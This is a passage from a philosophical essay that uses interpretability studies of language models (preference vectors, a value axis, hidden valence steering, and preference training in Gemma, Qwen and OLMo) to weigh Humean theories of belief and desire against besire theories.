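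### Removing the vector, and the gap between layers

Gilg and colleagues also removed the preference vector's direction from Gemma's activations. The model made the same choice as before on 98 to 99 percent of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more of its choices, leaving 75 to 97 percent the same.

When the researchers removed the direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the probe predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics, though it did badly on new ones. The model still had other sources of the same evaluative information, so any motivation that remained doesn't show that motivation can exist without evaluation.

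The result counts against treating the preference vector as the whole of a besire. If this one vector were both Gemma's judgment that a task is good and its motivation to do it, removing the vector should have affected many choices. An anti-Humean would have to say that the besire is spread over several directions, which makes it harder to claim that no intervention could separate the judgment from the motivation.

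Predictions were most accurate at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23 and mostly failed outside layers 17 to 26. The probe for layer 23 still predicted utilities at 0.87, so a single vector at that layer works well for both prediction and steering. This weakens a Humean's case for treating the difference in layers as the gap between a belief and a desire.

A simpler explanation is that by layer 32 the model's evaluation of the tasks can still be read but can no longer be changed. To find where Gemma stores its choice, the researchers copied activations from the end of one prompt into another that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. Copying them at any single layer from 28 to 34 reversed the choice more than half the time. Copying them before layer 25 or after layer 34 had almost no effect. The model apparently evaluates the tasks first, records a choice at the end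 of the prompt, and then uses that record to begin its answer.

The record is more like an intention than a desire. When the researchers replaced both tasks in the second prompt with unrelated ones, the copied activations reversed 31 percent of choices, down from 84 percent when the tasks were the same. So part of what they copied was an instruction to take whichever task was in a certain position. Humeans and besire theorists both accept that Ruth's intention to take the second job on a list differs from her reason for wanting it, so finding the two at different layers of the model favours neither side.

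In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe read utilities even better than in Gemma but hardly steered choices. At the layer where it read best, moving from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one changed the probability of a choice by 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The probe may have found an evaluation that does not motivate. But the test used only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends different tokens through different components, which can weaken this kind of steering. Qwen's choices must also depend on something, and failing to steer them with one vector does not show what that is.

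### An expectation of success

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied a direction that is easier to classify, though it sounds like another besire. (This is a different Jiang from the one who studied the origins of linear representations.) In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from that point on. The researchers asked whether Qwen3-8B similarly represents how likely its current approach is to succeed.

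The axis comes from 300 artificial conversations about a guessing game. A player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player has worked out the rule, success in the next paragraph is in doubt until the decisive point, here the dash, and assured afterwards. The axis is the average difference, across all the conversations, between the model's representations of the words after that point and those of the words before it. With 25 new rules, the axis scored a random word after the decisive point higher than a random word before it more than 95 percent of the time.

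The axis also tracked success outside the game. After Qwen answered a question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, its activations were higher along the axis when it was confident in its answer. They fell just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. They were also higher for working code than for code with its lines shuffled, though ordinary bugs made less difference.

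Steering Qwen towards high value made it change course less often and write code with fewer explanations. It also made Qwen say more often that its answer was correct. When asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, Qwen said "yes" less often under the same steering, so the steering was not just making "yes" more likely.

We would expect all of this from a belief. Ruth keeps driving while she is sure she is on the right road, and stops to look at the map when she begins to doubt it. The value axis can represent correctly or incorrectly whether an answer will succeed, and its effects make sense if the model also has a standing tendency to seek correct answers, so there is no need to call it a besire.

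### Confidence without preference

Jiang and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to produce the preferred one more often. They trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. After training, the copies picked their word 88 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. The share of trials in which the preferred word scored highest on the value axis rose from 21 to 36.2 percent.

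Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable the preferred word is. The increase appeared only when that word was in the model's own answer. In ten of the copies, they also measured the word in the user's list, where the share hardly changed, from 19.3 to 20.2 percent. Raising an option along the axis in the user's text also did not make the original model pick it more often.

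Ruth might be confident that she will find the train station without wanting to go there more than anywhere else. Similarly, the copies of Qwen acquired a strong preference for a word while its value in the user's list stayed the same. The value was higher once the word was in the answer, where it probably meant something like "this is going well". In coding problems, copies that had to use their preferred word in variable names wrote fewer comments, as if the word had made them more confident about the code.

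The same model has another direction that behaves more like a preference. Jiang and colleagues call it the boundary axis and built it by comparing a paragraph written just after the first +1 with the paragraph that earned it. After the preference training, the preferred word scored highest along this axis more often, both in the user's list and in the answer. When they pushed an option along the axis in the user's text, the original model picked it 44.1 percent of the time instead of 37.7 percent.

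A Humean can use this contrast as an example of an expectation and a preference being separate in one model. But the two axes concern different things, how well the model is doing and how good an option is, so they are not the two halves of a besire. To split the boundary axis itself, the Humean would still have to separate its role in representing an option as good from its role in making the model choose that option.

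We also can't assume that the preference vector in Gemma and the value axis in Qwen3-8B are different in the same way, since the two studies used different models and different choices. Perhaps Gemma's preference for a task partly reflects an expectation that it will do the task well. One reason to doubt this is that steering the options with the preference vector had a very large effect, while steering them with the value axis had none. To settle this, an experimenter would have to build both directions in one model and test them on the same pairs of tasks.

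### Preferring a place for no visible reason

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a valence vector for each of seven models. They took the mean difference in activations between short passages depicting positive states, such as contentment, and negative states, such as dread. They then removed the main ways in which activations vary on neutral text.

In their main experiment, a model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and describes each visit in a few sentences. The researchers steer the model along the valence vector during visits to one zone but not the other. They then turn the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

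The models tended to favour zones they had visited under positive steering. But steering had changed the descriptions, and anyone would avoid a zone described as "downright terrifying". Berg and Kaiser therefore had the models write all the descriptions without steering. They applied the steering only while a model reprocessed the finished text, which changed the stored results of its earlier computation (the key-value cache) and left every word the same. They measured the preference by

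m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone),

where each p is the probability the model gives to a zone's name. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, positive steering raised m from 1.78 to 3.53, so the odds in favour of the steered zone rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1.

The effect increased with steering strength and was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Random directions had much smaller effects on average. Gemma is the model whose choices the preference vector controlled almost completely. Berg and Kaiser steered it at layer 31, outside the range where Gilg and colleagues found that steering worked, so the choice of layer may explain the difference. Positive feeling and preference may also have different directions in Gemma.

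### Wanting the zone or judging it pleasant

When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather *avoid*, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. A tendency to name the steered zone would have pushed both answers the same way, so the reversal is good evidence against a mere output tendency, which the refusal experiments lacked. The reversal doesn't show whether the hidden state is a belief or a desire. If Ruth wants to go to the beach, she won't name the beach when you ask where she would rather not go.

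In most of the models, steering also changed their preference with little effect on how accurately they could repeat what they had written about a zone. This separates memory of a zone's contents from preference, but few besire theorists would be troubled by it. They can agree that remembering a scent of lavender is different from wanting to go back, and say that the besire is the representation of the zone as pleasant.

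The most revealing experiments varied who visited the zones. In some transcripts, the model read about visits by a woman called Maya. Steering during her visits affected the model's own choice about as much as steering during the model's visits, with ratios between the two effects of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. In a conversation that included visits by both Maya and the model, steering changed the model's prediction about Sam, who had visited neither zone, at least as much as it changed the model's own choice.

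If the hidden state were only a desire to return to the zone, it should have had less effect on predictions about Sam. Ruth doesn't infer that her brother wants a cigarette when she wants one, but if she thinks a café is pleasant, she will expect him to like it too. The results suggest that steering makes a model represent the zone as pleasant, and that this affects any choice for which pleasantness is relevant, whoever is choosing. Berg and Kaiser reach a similar view, that the induced state becomes a value of the zone.

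This somewhat favours the Humean. A belief that a zone is pleasant can explain both the model's choice and its prediction about Sam, with the desire for pleasant places coming from elsewhere. However, people sometimes project their own wants onto others, as when hungry people cook too much for their guests. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the prediction about Sam may be a failure to keep track of what he knows. A model that failed in that way could have a desire, or a besire, and wrongly attribute it to everyone.

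In a final experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use tools to remove steering or apply it to itself. It removed the strongest negative steering on about 35 percent of turns, negative steering of half that strength on 21 percent, positive steering on 4 to 5 percent, and steering along random directions on about 7 percent. Escaping a bad state both by calling a tool and by choosing another zone looks more like pursuing one end by different means than anything in the refusal experiments does. But this experiment didn't separate the effects of hidden states from the effects of words, so the model may have called a tool named "reset" because its own recent text sounded troubled.

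The model showed no comparable interest in positive steering. After being exposed to it at full strength, the model applied it to itself in 13.5 percent of conversations, compared with 10 percent when it had experienced no steering, a difference that could easily be chance. Good and bad may therefore not be two ends of one scale. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) reports that in three small models, activations that carry bad news have most effect on the reply between 14 and 27 percent of the way through the network, while those that carry good news have most effect between 53 and 66 percent. If this is right, a valence vector might have natural parts, one for good and one for bad, that are nothing like a belief and a desire. (The evidence is indirect, because Venkatesh's list of negative replies includes words as mild as "okay" and "noted".)

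### Before and after preference training

A Humean would most like to see a single representation that at first does not motivate and later does. Berg and Kaiser may have found one in OLMo-2-32B, whose developers released copies from several stages of training. They gave each copy the same transcripts and steering. Hidden valence had almost no effect on choice in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The effect was still small after training on example conversations, and grew to nearly its full size during direct preference optimisation.

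The valence vector hardly changed. Berg and Kaiser built one separately from each copy, and the cosine similarity between any two was at least 0.995. They conclude that preference training used an existing representation. In Humean terms, the base model could represent a passage as pleasant without being drawn to anything, and training added the desire. As with refusal, that desire might lie in the weights that connect the representation to choice.

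But the base model may have lacked both a motive and the training as an assistant that it needed to treat the question as a choice. The visible descriptions also had little effect on it, so it barely favoured a pleasant zone over a frightening one even when the text described the difference. If it didn't treat the question as a choice, its answers aren't evidence of what it wants.

The high cosines are also less decisive than they look. They show that the four copies distinguish cheerful passages from gloomy ones along the same direction at one layer, but not that the base model ever represents Zone K7 as a pleasant place. Preference training might have created a new representation of how good an option is, one that draws on the old distinction between cheerful and gloomy text. That new representation could be a besire even if the old one was not.

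In Qwen3-8B, preference training changed what the value axis responded to, since the preferred word began to score higher in the model's answers. In OLMo, training seems instead to have changed what a response along the valence vector leads to. In Lee and colleagues' terms, the first is a change in formation and the second a change in use. The Humean would have a representation that existed before it could motivate only if training changed its use and left its formation alone.

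An experimenter could test whether OLMo is such a case by giving the base model a text to complete. After the visits, the text might continue, "Of the two zones, the more pleasant was Zone", and the base model would supply the name. If hidden steering changed that name, the base model would represent the named zone as pleasant while showing no preference for it. If steering didn't change the name, the base model would lack that representation, and comparing it with the trained model would not show belief without desire.
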